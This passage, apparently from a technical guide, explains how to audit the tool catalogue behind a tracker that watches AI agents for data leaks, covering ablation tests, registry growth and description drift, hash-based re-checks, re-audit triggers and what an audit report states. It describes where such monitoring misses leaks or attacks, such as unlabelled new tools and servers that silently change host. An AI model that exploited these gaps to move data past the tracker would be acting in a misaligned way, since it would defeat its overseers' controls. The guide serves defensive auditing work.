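Suppose the company has 50 known flows. The tracker finds 36 with the current catalogue and 45 with the expanded one. Of the 14 flows missed with the current catalogue, the tracker misses nine because of gaps in the catalogue and five because of its own limits. Better tracking might recover those five, but the company would gain more by expanding its catalogue.

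Removing entries shows which ones matter most. If removing `read_email` loses 15 flows, a mistake in that entry would be serious, and someone should check it often. If removing another entry loses no known flows but stops 40 false alarms, that entry may not belong in the catalogue. But it could also be the only protection against an attack that hasn't happened yet, so the auditor should read the tool's code before deleting the entry.

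Removing catalogue entries one at a time can hide the importance of entries that overlap. If an agent reads a contract and saves a note about it, a tracker may be able to trace a later leak from either step. In that case, the tracker misses the leak only when both sources are removed, so related entries need to be tested together.

The test will also overstate the current catalogue's coverage if the company used that catalogue to find most of the known flows. Planted flows avoid this if the people who design them haven't seen the catalogue. Adding entries can produce false alarms or even hide a flow, as happened with FlowDroid, so the auditor should record new false alarms and missed flows as well as new detections.

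### When to repeat the audit

A catalogue becomes less complete as new tools appear. Afsar counted 16,548 servers in the official MCP registry on 14 July 2026 and 24,135 on 22 August, an increase of 46%. A complete list of the July servers would have covered at most 69% of the August servers.

A company's own inventory grows only when it connects new servers or existing ones add tools, but leaving new sensitive tools unlabelled still lowers the catalogue's recall. In the worked example, 274 of 2,000 tools were sensitive. If the company adds 200 tools with the same share of sensitive ones and labels none of them, recall falls from 88% to about 80%.

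Existing tools change as well. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the official registry for 89 days. Over a 30-day period, 11.9% of the servers present at the start changed some part of their registry entry, and 3.3% changed their description. Extrapolating from the daily rate of change would have given 36% instead of 11.9%, but the same servers kept changing their entries. The most active 5% of servers made 61% of all changes, and three quarters made none.

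In Bharti's test, re-checking the servers that had changed most often missed most of the servers that changed later. The test ranked servers by their past description changes and selected the top 5%. This selection included only about 20% of the known servers that later changed their description, because few servers had any previous changes to rank. It also missed every new server, and new servers accounted for roughly half of all description changes.

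Bharti instead recommends storing a hash of the text that someone judged. A hash is a short code calculated from the text, and it changes if the text does. The system re-checks a server when its hash changes, and also re-checks every server on a fixed schedule. Hashes changed about 39 times a day across the registry. Re-checking 19,000 servers on a schedule would mean about 2,700 checks a day if repeated weekly, or 630 if repeated monthly.

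Bharti studied the short description in each registry entry, which is limited to 100 characters, not the descriptions of individual tools. The rates therefore don't show how quickly a catalogue of tools goes out of date. The method still applies if the company hashes each tool's name, description, schemas and annotations as the server returns them.

A matching hash doesn't prove that the tool behaves as before. Kraishan compared successive versions of 8,900 servers and found that 370 (4.2%) had moved to a different host but kept their registry name. Most of these moves were probably routine, but an agent's data would still have gone to a new destination. A server can also change its code without changing its description or address. The company should also record the host and package version, and regularly repeat the behavioural tests on important remote tools.

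The copy of the inventory must also be current when someone labels it. Bharti found that 747 of 18,543 judgements from a working scanner (4%) applied to descriptions that servers no longer published. In 379 of those cases, the scanner's copy was already outdated when the scanner read it.

These findings suggest several events that should prompt a new check:

- **A new tool or server:** label it before an agent can call it.
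- **A change in a tool's definition, version or host:** suspend the old label until someone has reviewed the change.
- **A change in the company's rules:** review every affected label, for example if a supplier no longer counts as an insider.
- **A leak or attack that the tracker missed:** look for the missing entry and for similar tools.
- **A fixed date, such as the end of each quarter:** draw a new random sample, even if nothing seems to have changed.

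### What an audit report should state

A single recall figure is hard to interpret without knowing how the auditor obtained it. The report should include the following items.

| Item | Details to give |
|---|---|
| Inventory | date, method, number of tools and resources, and any servers that the auditor couldn't reach |
| Definitions | meaning of each role, and who counts as an outsider |
| Sample | number of listed and unlisted tools, any groups, and the random seed |
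| Labelling | number of labellers, evidence they saw, agreement before discussion, and unclear cases |
| Coverage | precision and recall for each role, with intervals, counted by tool and by use |
| Behavioural tests | tools that ran, tools that didn't, effects recorded, and labels that proved wrong |
| Flow tests | origin of the known flows, version of the tracker, and flows lost or gained with each change |
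| Corrections | entries added or removed, and whether the figures describe the catalogue before or after them |
| Validity | versions and hashes that the labels apply to, and the events that require a new check |
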